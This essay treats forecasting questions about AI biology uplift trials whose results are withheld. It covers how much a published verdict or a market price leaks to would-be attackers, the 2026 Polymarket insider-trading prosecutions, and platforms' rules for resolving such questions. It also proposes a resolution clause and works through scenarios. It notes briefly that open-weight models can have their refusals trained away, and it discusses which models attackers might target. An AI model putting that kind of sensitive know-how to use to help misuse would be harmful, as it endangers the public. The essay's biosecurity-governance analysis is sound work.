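The trial had only a small effect on estimates of outbreak risk. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters thought the trial was a better guide to whether novices could make a virus in a laboratory than to whether an outbreak would occur. That seems right, because an outbreak also depends on motives, safeguards and luck.

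For the example question, the closest public link would be an open trial with the same design. After seeing Active Site's results, the panel's median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a doubling would require 13.2%, so both forecasts imply No. The panel made them before SecureBio and RAND reported that newer models had stopped making several of the important mistakes.

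Even an exact repeat with the same model could give a different answer, because the example question is about the result of one particular trial. Suppose the model truly doubles the completion rate from 6% to 12%. A trial with 77 people in each group would have only a slightly better than even chance of showing a doubling, and two such trials would give different answers about half the time.

Suppose an open trial finds a doubling 60% of the time when the secret trial did, and 17% of the time when it did not. If the open trial finds a doubling, the probability that the secret trial did too rises from 30% to 60%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 17%. If models instead pass a benchmark 90% of the time when the secret trial found a doubling and 80% of the time when it did not, a pass would raise the probability from 30% to only 33%.

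An open trial deserves its own question, and forecasters should take its result seriously. But if a resolver used that result to answer the secret question, 40% of her Yes resolutions would be wrong, so she should leave the secret question to its default rule.

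## What a verdict, a market price or a question can give away

Any remedy that gives a resolver the answer also gives it to everyone who reads the resolution, including would-be attackers. A sponsor could therefore object that even a one-word verdict creates some of the risk that withholding the report was meant to prevent.

### What an attacker learns from one word

Suppose the sponsor of the example trial publishes the sentence "The trial found a doubling." An attacker learns that a frontier model helped beginners with practical laboratory work, at least on that task. If the sponsor names the model, the attacker also learns which one to try first. He doesn't learn what the participants asked, which stage went better, or how the stand-in task corresponds to dangerous work. He also can't infer that success is likely, because a success rate of 2% with the model and 1% without it would be a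 doubling too.

Some of this is already public, since OpenAI treats its flagship models as High risk in biology. A Yes verdict from a laboratory study would still be new information, because Active Site's study had a null result.

### Measuring the leak

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a verdict reveals. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A reader who gives a doubling a 30% chance starts with slightly less uncertainty than that:

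−0.30 × log₂(0.30) − 0.70 × log₂(0.70) = 0.88 bits

A truthful verdict removes all of it. But selective publication removes most of it too, if the reader knows that the trial took place and knows the sponsor's publication rates (40% of doublings and 90% of null results). In 75 of 100 trials the sponsor publishes and no uncertainty remains. In the other 25 the reader puts the chance of a doubling at 72%, which leaves 0.86 bits:

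Average uncertainty remaining = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.21 bits

Average uncertainty removed = 0.88 − 0.21 = 0.67 bits

Always publishing a verdict would therefore reveal only another 0.21 bits on average, and it would let the platform resolve the 25 questions in 100 that it now has to void or answer by default. On these figures, withholding the verdict does more harm than good, because it hides little from a careful reader and prevents the question from being properly resolved.

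Nearly all of the 0.67-bit average comes from the trials that the sponsor publishes. When the sponsor stays silent, the reader's estimate jumps from 30% to 72%, but her uncertainty only falls from 0.88 bits to 0.86, because she has gone from leaning towards No to leaning about as strongly towards Yes.

Bits do not measure harm. Learning the answer to a question with a 30% chance of "yes" provides 0.88 bits on average, whether the question is about rain or AI uplift. The model's name can provide more bits than the verdict, since identifying one of eight equally likely models takes three bits.

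Harm depends on what people do with the information. Suppose an attacker will try a model if he thinks the chance of a doubling is at least 60%. If the sponsor always publishes a verdict, he tries the model after 30 of 100 trials. If the sponsor publishes selectively, he tries it after the 12 published doublings and the 25 trials where the sponsor publishes nothing, for a total of 37. A more cautious attacker, who needs a chance of at least 80%, also acts after 30 trials if the sponsor always publishes, but after only 12 if it publishes selectively. Selective publication therefore makes the cautious attacker act less often and the other slightly more often, and nobody knows which kind is more common.

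Secrecy works better if outsiders do not know that there was a trial. When they thought there was only a 50% chance of one, silence lowered their estimate only from 15% to 14%. A sponsor that registers its trial publicly gives up that protection, which is a drawback of the registers that forecasters need.

### When knowing that something is possible was enough

History gives some support to the sponsor's objection. In a 1999 memo, which a *Wall Street Journal* reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a biological programme, but it had not produced a usable weapon by the time the Taliban fell in 2001. Shiro Ishii, the founder of Japan's germ-warfare programme, reportedly argued that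 weapons banned by the 1925 Geneva Protocol must be worth having.

Nobody published a method in either case. People who wanted to prevent the weapons drew attention to them, and that was apparently enough to prompt someone to look into them. But these are anecdotes, and nobody has counted the people who read the same warnings and did nothing.

Silence can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. Soviet spies were already reporting on the Western work, so his letter was at most one cause of the Soviet bomb programme.

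*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) recommends comparing how much information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. A bare verdict does fairly well by that test. Officials deciding on safeguards and companies deciding on a release can act on a Yes without knowing the method. A Yes also gives an attacker a reason to try, but the attacker still has to work out the method.

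### Models that nobody can recall

A verdict is more dangerous if it names a model that has no effective safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can respond to a bad result by tightening the filters and closing suspicious accounts. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take back the copies. A verdict such as "The trial found a doubling with open-weight Model Y" would direct attackers to a tool that stays available indefinitely.

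The case for withholding an open-weight model's name is strong, because delay gives defenders time to prepare but does not make the model safer.

A Yes is less hazardous when the trial tested a hosted model with its safeguards off, because the public cannot use that version. But a Yes still suggests how much an attacker would gain by getting round the filters.

### How prices leak

A market can reveal a result before the sponsor publishes anything. Suppose a share in the example question costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the question resolves Yes. The sponsor has promised a verdict in December, and in November one of its staff sees that the trial found a doubling. She expects to make 70 cents on the first share she buys. With the automated market maker described earlier, and b set at 100, she could raise the price from 30 to 90 cents by buying about 304 shares for $195, and they would pay out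 $304. Anyone watching the price would have a strong hint weeks before the announcement.

If the default rule resolves silence as No, a sponsor who plans to stay silent can profit by buying No shares, even though she knows the true answer is Yes. The price then falls towards zero and misleads everyone who reads it as a forecast of the trial's result. If silence instead voids the question and traders get their money back, she gains nothing by trading on a result that will never come out. This is another reason to void such questions in real-money markets.

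#### The cases of 2026

In 2026, prosecutors in two countries alleged that people had used military secrets to bet on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet mostly with cryptocurrency.

The larger case concerns Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that from about 8 December 2025 he helped plan the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December and began betting the next day. He staked roughly $33,034 in about 13 bets on outcomes such as Maduro being "out" by 31 January. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made about $409,881.

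He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, also sued him. The CFTC's charges were its first for insider trading over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). A judge has ruled that he cannot challenge the civil case while the criminal one continues, according to Law360's *Soldier Must Wait To Argue CFTC Case Over Maduro Trades*.

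Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors argue that their theory is old, because he allegedly profited from information he had promised to keep confidential (ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026)). His lawyers answer that he was gambling, and that his contracts were not "swaps", the kind of financial contract the commodities law covers. The judge seemed sceptical of that defence in October and called the swap "just part of it" (Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026)). The trial was due to open on 7 December with the swap question still undecided (Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026)).

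Israeli prosecutors had acted first, indicting an air force reservist and a civilian on 12 February over bets on the timing of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran. JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* (2026) reports that the reservist allegedly tipped off his friend after a secret briefing and suggested a bigger bet. The two made $152,331 on three bets. The civilian also shared the messages with five friends on WhatsApp, so the secret spread outside the market too.

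Reports differ on the charges. Michigan Public's *Israel accuses two of using military secrets to place Polymarket bets* (2026) lists bribery and obstruction of justice, and JNS adds serious security offences, but according to Ynet's *IDF reservist, civilian charged with using state secrets to bet*, there are no national security charges. The military has discharged the reservist, and the state wants to seize the proceeds.

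Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted by Michigan Public, warned that such bets endanger troops by "signaling to your enemies what may happen". Neither prosecution establishes that an enemy noticed the bets. In the Venezuelan case, the only press reports of unusual trading that the Justice Department mentions came after the raid. The cases are better evidence that people with secrets will trade on them than that adversaries will notice the trades in time.

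Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* describes a third case, closer to an AI company's situation, in which a former Google software engineer is accused of making over $1.2 million on Polymarket from the company's confidential information. An AI developer's staff might face similar accusations if they traded on an unpublished uplift result. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users Insider Information Is Not Fair Game* (2026) points out that trading on an employer's confidential information can breach a duty to the employer.

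#### What the platforms and the regulator changed

On 23 March Polymarket clarified that its ban on trading that breaches a duty of confidence also covers secondhand information, and it expressly barred people who can influence an event from betting on it. The same day its rival Kalshi announced technical barriers to stop politicians trading on their own campaigns and athletes on their own leagues (Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026)). Polymarket's changes also cover its offshore exchange, where most of its trading takes place, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). After Van Dyke's arrest the company promised more internal monitoring (ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026)). By August it had referred dozens of its traders to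 the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026).

On an uplift question, the ban on trading by people who can influence the event would plausibly cover whoever decides whether to publish the result. It would be hard to enforce against someone who trades through a friend's account.

In June the CFTC (2026) proposed rules on event contracts, including a process for deciding when to prohibit contracts on war, terrorism and assassination (Investment Executive's *CFTC seeks rules for risky bets*). Its chair, Michael Selig, warned that insiders could profit from national security secrets and that bad actors could move prices to send false signals. TMGM's *CFTC proposes framework to review terrorism, war, assassination-related contracts on prediction markets* also reports his concern that such contracts can be difficult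 to resolve. It is unclear whether the proposal would cover the example question, because a harmless laboratory trial is not an act of terrorism.

### Questions that work as lists of milestones

A question can be hazardous before anyone answers it. Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms pedantically, which is usually good advice but is risky here. Suppose a platform wants early warning of dangerous AI and opens ten questions, one for each practical obstacle that specialists think still stops beginners. Each describes exactly what overcoming the obstacle would involve. Even if no single question contains a secret, together they form a list of the obstacles, compiled with expert help, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The forecasts show which obstacles the crowd expects to be overcome first, and each Yes resolution shows that one has been overcome.

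Public comments can also reveal hazardous information. A forecaster who wants to justify an estimate of 80% has a reason to explain exactly how a model could help, and another forecaster may correct her mistakes.

| Risky wording | What it gives away | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| A separate question for each stage of the work | Which stages matter, and which one models may master next | One question about the whole workflow |
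| The organism or technique that worries specialists | A target worth investigating | "A harmless stand-in workflow" |
| A named model with its safeguards off | Which model is worth the effort of getting round its safeguards | "A frontier model", which an attester identifies privately |

Safer question wording leaves more room for dispute. The question writer can prevent some of these disputes by giving the resolver a full private definition and publishing its hash, but forecasters would still have to take someone's word that the definition was fair.

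### Ways to give away less

Using a harmless stand-in task reduces the danger most, because even a leaked protocol then describes ordinary laboratory work. The explanation of why the task is a good stand-in is more sensitive, since it links each harmless step to a dangerous one. The sponsor can publish the names of the specialists who approved the task but keep their reasoning private.

Grouped verdicts hide which model produced the result. Suppose a sponsor tests five models, each with an independent 30% chance of producing a doubling, and publishes only whether at least one did. The chance of a Yes is 83%. After a Yes, the probability that any particular model produced a doubling rises from 30% to only 36%. A verdict naming the model would raise it to 100%. Grouping protects less than these figures suggest if an attacker can easily try all five models. A grouped verdict also can't resolve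 a question about a single model unless the verdict is No.

Delaying disclosure of a result gives the developer of a hosted model time to improve its safeguards, but the market price can reveal the result early if trading continues after someone knows it. The platform should therefore close trading before the first participant enters the laboratory. This would forgo any later improvement in the forecasts, which seems acceptable because much of that improvement might come from leaks. Using points instead of money gives insiders less reason to cheat, though some will still do so to rank higher on a leaderboard.

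Biosecurity specialists should review a question's wording before it opens. They should also review the platform's related questions as a set, because together they may reveal a list of obstacles that no single question does. Removing a question later is a poor substitute, since people may have copied it and will wonder why it disappeared. The reviewers should not know the trial's result, because if a specialist who had seen it asked the platform to remove a question, forecasters could probably guess the result.

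## A resolution clause for withheld findings, worked through

Forecasting platforms already have rules for missing or disputed evidence. Some would suit a withheld uplift result, and others would make the problem worse.

### How platforms handle missing evidence

Metaculus can cancel a question by resolving it as Ambiguous or, since April 2023, by annulling it. Administrators can annul a question if the truth is clear but events have overturned one of the question's assumptions. Question writers often assume, without saying so, that an organisation will release information about an event. A question about a trial whose findings are withheld could therefore be resolved as Ambiguous or annulled, and forecasters get no score in either case.

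Another Metaculus policy is riskier for uplift questions. If a question's source becomes unavailable or inadequate, administrators try to replace it with an equivalent unless the question forbids this. An administrator might decide that a developer's risk rating is the nearest equivalent to a missing trial report, although the rating doesn't measure what the trial measured. An uplift question should therefore rule out substitute sources.

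Administrators also want questions they can resolve quickly. Metaculus' *Question writing* sets a limit of about 15 minutes, with exceptions for important questions. Comparing an evaluator's statement with a detailed definition would probably take longer, so the example question would need an exception or an outside panel.

Even a carefully worded question can end up annulled if the data needed to resolve it are unavailable. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and had an expert forecaster resolve 100 of them by hand. The expert judged that three needed annulling, all because data were unavailable. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the figures. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus'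 historical annulment rate at about 8%.

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade with real money, names a source in each contract. Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi may pay both sides at the last traded price if it cannot determine the outcome. A Yes share that last traded at 30 cents then pays 30 cents. If there is no such price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, a committee decides the split and nobody can appeal.

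That rule would work badly for a withheld trial. Once traders realise that no result is coming, a share is worth the price of the last trade. Somebody with many Yes shares could raise that price by buying a few more just before the close, and then be paid the higher price for all of them. The committee could overrule that price, but it would have no better evidence of what the trial found.

Traders may also overlook such terms. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a $21.7 million Kalshi market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date. After reports of his death in February 2026, many traders expected the market to resolve Yes, but the published terms called for settlement at the last price before the death. Kalshi followed the terms and then reimbursed traders' fees and net losses.

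On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. If people dispute two proposals in a row, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote, and the whole process takes four to six days. Their options include "Unknown/50-50" (Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*). Voters chose it for a market that had no objective test for whether Joe Biden was "senile" during a debate (Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*).

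If silence about the example trial led to an even split, a Yes share would be worth 24.5 cents at the publication rates used throughout. Published doublings would contribute 12 cents, and silent trials, which pay half, would contribute 12.5 cents. The total is close to the true 30% only by luck, because the rule pulls every price towards 50 cents.

A dispute on Polymarket also shows why a question needs separate deadlines for the event and the proof. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the dispute was worth roughly $79 million and concerned whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed sales made between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket clarified that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the voters chose No.

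Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money, voids unclear questions more readily. If the creator of such a question is inactive, moderators void it unless three of them agree on an answer.

### AI questions that lost their evidence

The clearest AI example concerns a model's size rather than its dangers. In Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020), 110 forecasters gave a median answer of about 3.6 trillion. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the number, citing competition and safety. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, probably because the number was missing, although the listed resolution date, 1 January 2023, is earlier than the release.

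A change in the source can have much the same effect. For example, three questions asked what pre-safeguard risk scores OpenAI would report for its models by the end of 2025.

Metaculus' question *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* had a forecast of 15%. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in its safety framework. Read literally, the question should resolve No unless a High score had already appeared, but that would not show how persuasive later models were. Someone who thought the question was about the models themselves could argue for annulling it.

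Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* had a forecast of 10%. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but its new framework had no combined rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, so a resolver could defend either answer. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025* resolved Yes, because OpenAI had given o3-mini a Medium score for model autonomy in January, before it split up that category.

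### The clause

For the example question, a platform could publish the following terms before forecasting opens:

> A trial qualifies if it runs between 1 July and 31 December 2027 and randomly assigns novices to use either a frontier model with its misuse safeguards off, or the internet without any AI model. Both groups must attempt the same harmless stand-in laboratory workflow, and the sponsor must have stated publicly that this was the first such trial it started. If the sources below cover several trials, only the one that started first counts. The trial found a doubling if the share of people who completed the whole workflow was at least twice as high in the model group, and at least one person in that group completed it. People who left early count as not completing. The pass mark is the one set before the trial, or a later one that the analysts adopted before they knew who was in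 which group. A panel of three named people will resolve the question using the highest-ranked of these sources that gives an answer by 31 December 2028: (1) a public report by the people who ran the trial; (2) a public verdict by an evaluator that this question names and that has checked the trial's individual records; or (3) a public verdict by the sponsor, in words and on a date that it registered before the trial began. If there is no such source, the panel will void the question rather than use any other source. If the panel resolves the question from a verdict and a higher-ranked source appears before the end of 2028, it will correct the resolution if necessary.

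The platform should also publish the conditions for each source:

| Source | Wording that counts | Conflicts that disqualify it | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trial | The number of people in each group and the number who completed | The people who graded the work stood to gain from a particular result | The authors may remove anything except those numbers, the dates, the pass mark and the description of the groups |
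| Named evaluator's verdict | "The trial found a doubling" or "The trial did not find a doubling", as this question defines it | The evaluator helped to run the trial, its fee depended on the result, the developer owns part of it, or the developer could veto the verdict | The evaluator must state that nothing withheld would change the answer |
| Registered verdict | One of the same two sentences, unchanged | The people who cleared the sentences for release already knew the result | The sponsor may withhold everything else, but must also state that nothing withheld would change the answer |

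The report has to give counts because rounded percentages can hide whether the completion rate doubled. If 23 of 200 people completed the task with the model and 12 of 200 without it, the rate slightly less than doubled, but a sponsor could truthfully report 12% against 6%. An evaluator can check the exact figures privately and publish only the verdict.

A developer may publish its own trial, because forbidding this would exclude many of the likely trials. An evaluator may accept an ordinary fee if it discloses it. Relying on a developer for access is a weakness, but disqualifying every evaluator that does so would leave almost nobody on the list.

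The registered verdict ranks lowest because the sponsor counts its own results and nobody has to check them. If the sponsor misses the registered date and no other source resolves the question, the panel has to void it.

The panel only checks whether a public document meets the published terms. It never sees the withheld evidence, so its members do not need security clearances. Members should not forecast on the question or work for the developer, the sponsor or a named evaluator.

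### Forecasting disclosure separately

Under this clause, forecasters will estimate the chance of a doubling among trials whose results come out. To find out how many results they expect to see, the platform should open a companion question:

> By 31 December 2028, will a report or verdict that meets the terms of the uplift question become public, whatever it found?

This question never needs to be voided, because it resolves No if nobody runs a trial, if a sponsor withholds the result, or if the only public statements don't meet the terms.

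The uplift question then works like one half of a Metaculus conditional pair. Forecasters answer it assuming the companion question resolves Yes, and their forecasts are not scored if the companion resolves No.

Together, the two forecasts also put limits on the true chance of a doubling. Suppose, as in the example, that a trial is certain to take place. Write d for the forecast that a qualifying result will appear and m for the forecast that such a result will show a doubling. Then:

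d × m ≤ true chance of a doubling ≤ d × m + (1 − d)

The lower limit assumes that none of the withheld trials found a doubling, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. With the original publication rates, d is 0.75 and m is 0.16, so the true chance lies between 12% and 37%. Suppose named evaluators and registered verdicts reveal half of the results that sponsors would have withheld, whatever those results were. Then d rises to 0.875 and m to 0.24, and the range narrows to between 21% and 33.5%. Both ranges include the true figure of 30%, but the narrower one is much more useful to someone deciding how worried to be.

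Insiders can easily exploit the companion question because the sponsor's staff can decide the answer. In a comparable case in August, Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) found that George Santos had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making misleading public statements about his plans. He made $17,839.57, and Kalshi imposed a penalty of $71,356 and suspended him permanently. Kalshi's rules bar anyone from trading who has important non-public information about an event or works for the contract's source. On the uplift question, that should exclude staff who know the result at the sponsor or any named evaluator.

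Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets* reports that the exchange will make users verify their employer before trading on some markets. This check would help enforce such a ban. Using points instead of money would reduce the temptation and avoid questions about the CFTC's new rule on contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the CFTC finalized the rule on 4 December and that it takes effect 60 days after publication.

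### Four ways it could go

In each of these invented scenarios, the trial itself meets the terms and no better evidence appears by the end of 2028.

| What the public sees | Uplift question | Companion question |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted positive trial, with a named evaluator's attestation | Yes | Yes |
| A reassuring sentence that only the developer has quoted | Void | No |
| A newspaper report in which anonymous officials describe a classified result | Void | No |
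| Contradictory verdicts from two named evaluators | Depends on why they disagree | Yes |

#### The redacted trial

In March 2028 the sponsor publishes a report with all the completion counts blacked out. It states that novices with the model did "substantially better", which does not answer the question. But a named evaluator writes that it has checked every participant's group and result, that the trial found a doubling as the question defines it, and that nothing withheld would change this answer. The panel enters Yes on that basis. The evaluator may be wrong, but the panel can apply the clause without the counts.

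If the evaluator had written only that the redactions did not materially affect its conclusions, the panel should ask it to publish the stronger assurance. Without that assurance, the question would be void.

#### The reassuring quotation

A developer's safety report quotes unnamed experts who found that its model "gave beginners little practical help". This resembles the sentence OpenAI quoted about GPT-6.2 and new biological threats. "Little" could describe a doubling from 1% to 2%. The experts have not published their own verdict, and nothing shows that they checked the trial's records.

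The panel should void the question even if it believes the experts. If it resolved No on the basis of reassuring quotations while developers kept alarming ones private, the question could easily resolve No but hardly ever Yes. Metaculus warns about the opposite imbalance, in which a question can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled, because it biases forecasts and creates bad incentives.

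#### The anonymous officials

A newspaper reports that, according to two officials, a classified government trial found that an AI model "more than doubled" beginners' success. The story cannot resolve this question, because the officials may have been describing a single stage of the work or a comparison with another model, and nobody can ask them. Accepting their account would also reward leaks, which could be crimes. The story may well be true, though, and forecasters should take it seriously when they answer later questions.

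A vaguer clause would invite disputes. Polymarket's market on Khamenei relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", and Breen describes how traders argued over whether the reports published on 28 February amounted to one. Journalists could go on to confirm that event because it was public, whereas further reports on a classified trial might only repeat what the same two officials said.

If a government body then confirmed the result on the record, whether that confirmation counted would depend on the body's role. A named testing institute that had checked someone else's trial could publish a qualifying verdict. An agency that had run the trial itself would need either to have registered its two possible sentences beforehand or to publish the counts.

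#### The evaluators who disagree

Suppose that each group had 100 people, and that 12 in the model group and 6 in the internet group completed the workflow. The first evaluator counts everyone and reports a doubling. The second leaves out the people who quit, 2 from the model group and 8 from the internet group. This gives rates of 12 out of 98, or 12.2%, and 6 out of 92, or 6.5%. The ratio is 1.88, so the second evaluator reports no doubling.

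The panel can settle this without seeing any of these numbers by asking both evaluators how they treated people who left early. The clause counts those people as not completing, so the first evaluator is right and the question resolves Yes.

Suppose both evaluators counted everyone but disagreed about whether one sample met the pass mark. The first accepts it and finds 12 completions with the model, while the second rejects it and finds 11. The panel has no grounds to prefer either count, so it should void the question unless the sponsor lets a third named evaluator examine that sample. The companion question still resolves Yes, because qualifying verdicts appeared.

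The clause accepts one verdict for either answer, and the panel can ask for a second without requiring it. Sponsors are more likely to pressure evaluators to hide a doubling than to invent one, which is a reason to require two verdicts for a No. But that requirement would skew resolutions toward Yes even if every verdict were correct. Suppose 30 of 100 trials found a doubling, and a second evaluator were available for only half of the trials. All 30 doublings would resolve Yes, but only 35 of the 70 null results would resolve No, so the calibrated forecast would rise from 30% to 46%.

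### What the clause costs

A platform that resolved silence as No would never have to void the example question. Under this clause, it would void the question for 12 or 13 of every 100 trials, even if evaluators and registered verdicts revealed half of the results that sponsors would otherwise withhold. That is noticeably worse than Metaculus' overall rate of about 8%.

The clause also depends on very few evaluators. Those best able to check a laboratory trial are often the ones that sponsors want to help run it. SecureBio, for example, worked with Scale AI on its study of computer-based biology tasks. If SecureBio also worked with the sponsor of the example trial, the conflict rule would remove it from the list, and a platform could be left with evaluators who know AI models well but have never run a laboratory. If the sponsor also refused them access, no one on the list could check the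 trial.

A forecaster who answered in June 2027, before the trial began, might also have to wait until the end of 2028 for a score. On a real-money exchange that pays no interest, a trader with $100 tied up for those 18 months would forgo about $6 in interest, assuming a rate of 4% a year. An exchange can reduce that loss by paying interest, which Kalshi's rulebook allows on members' accounts. A real-money market would also have to either hold its payouts until the end of 2028 or give up the option of correcting a verdict when a fuller report appears.

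An earlier cut-off would shorten the wait but void more questions, and even this cut-off will sometimes fall before the findings are published. If the sponsor publishes its counts in February 2029, for example, the question stays void. Metaculus corrects resolutions that were wrong on the information available at the time, but voiding this question would have been correct.
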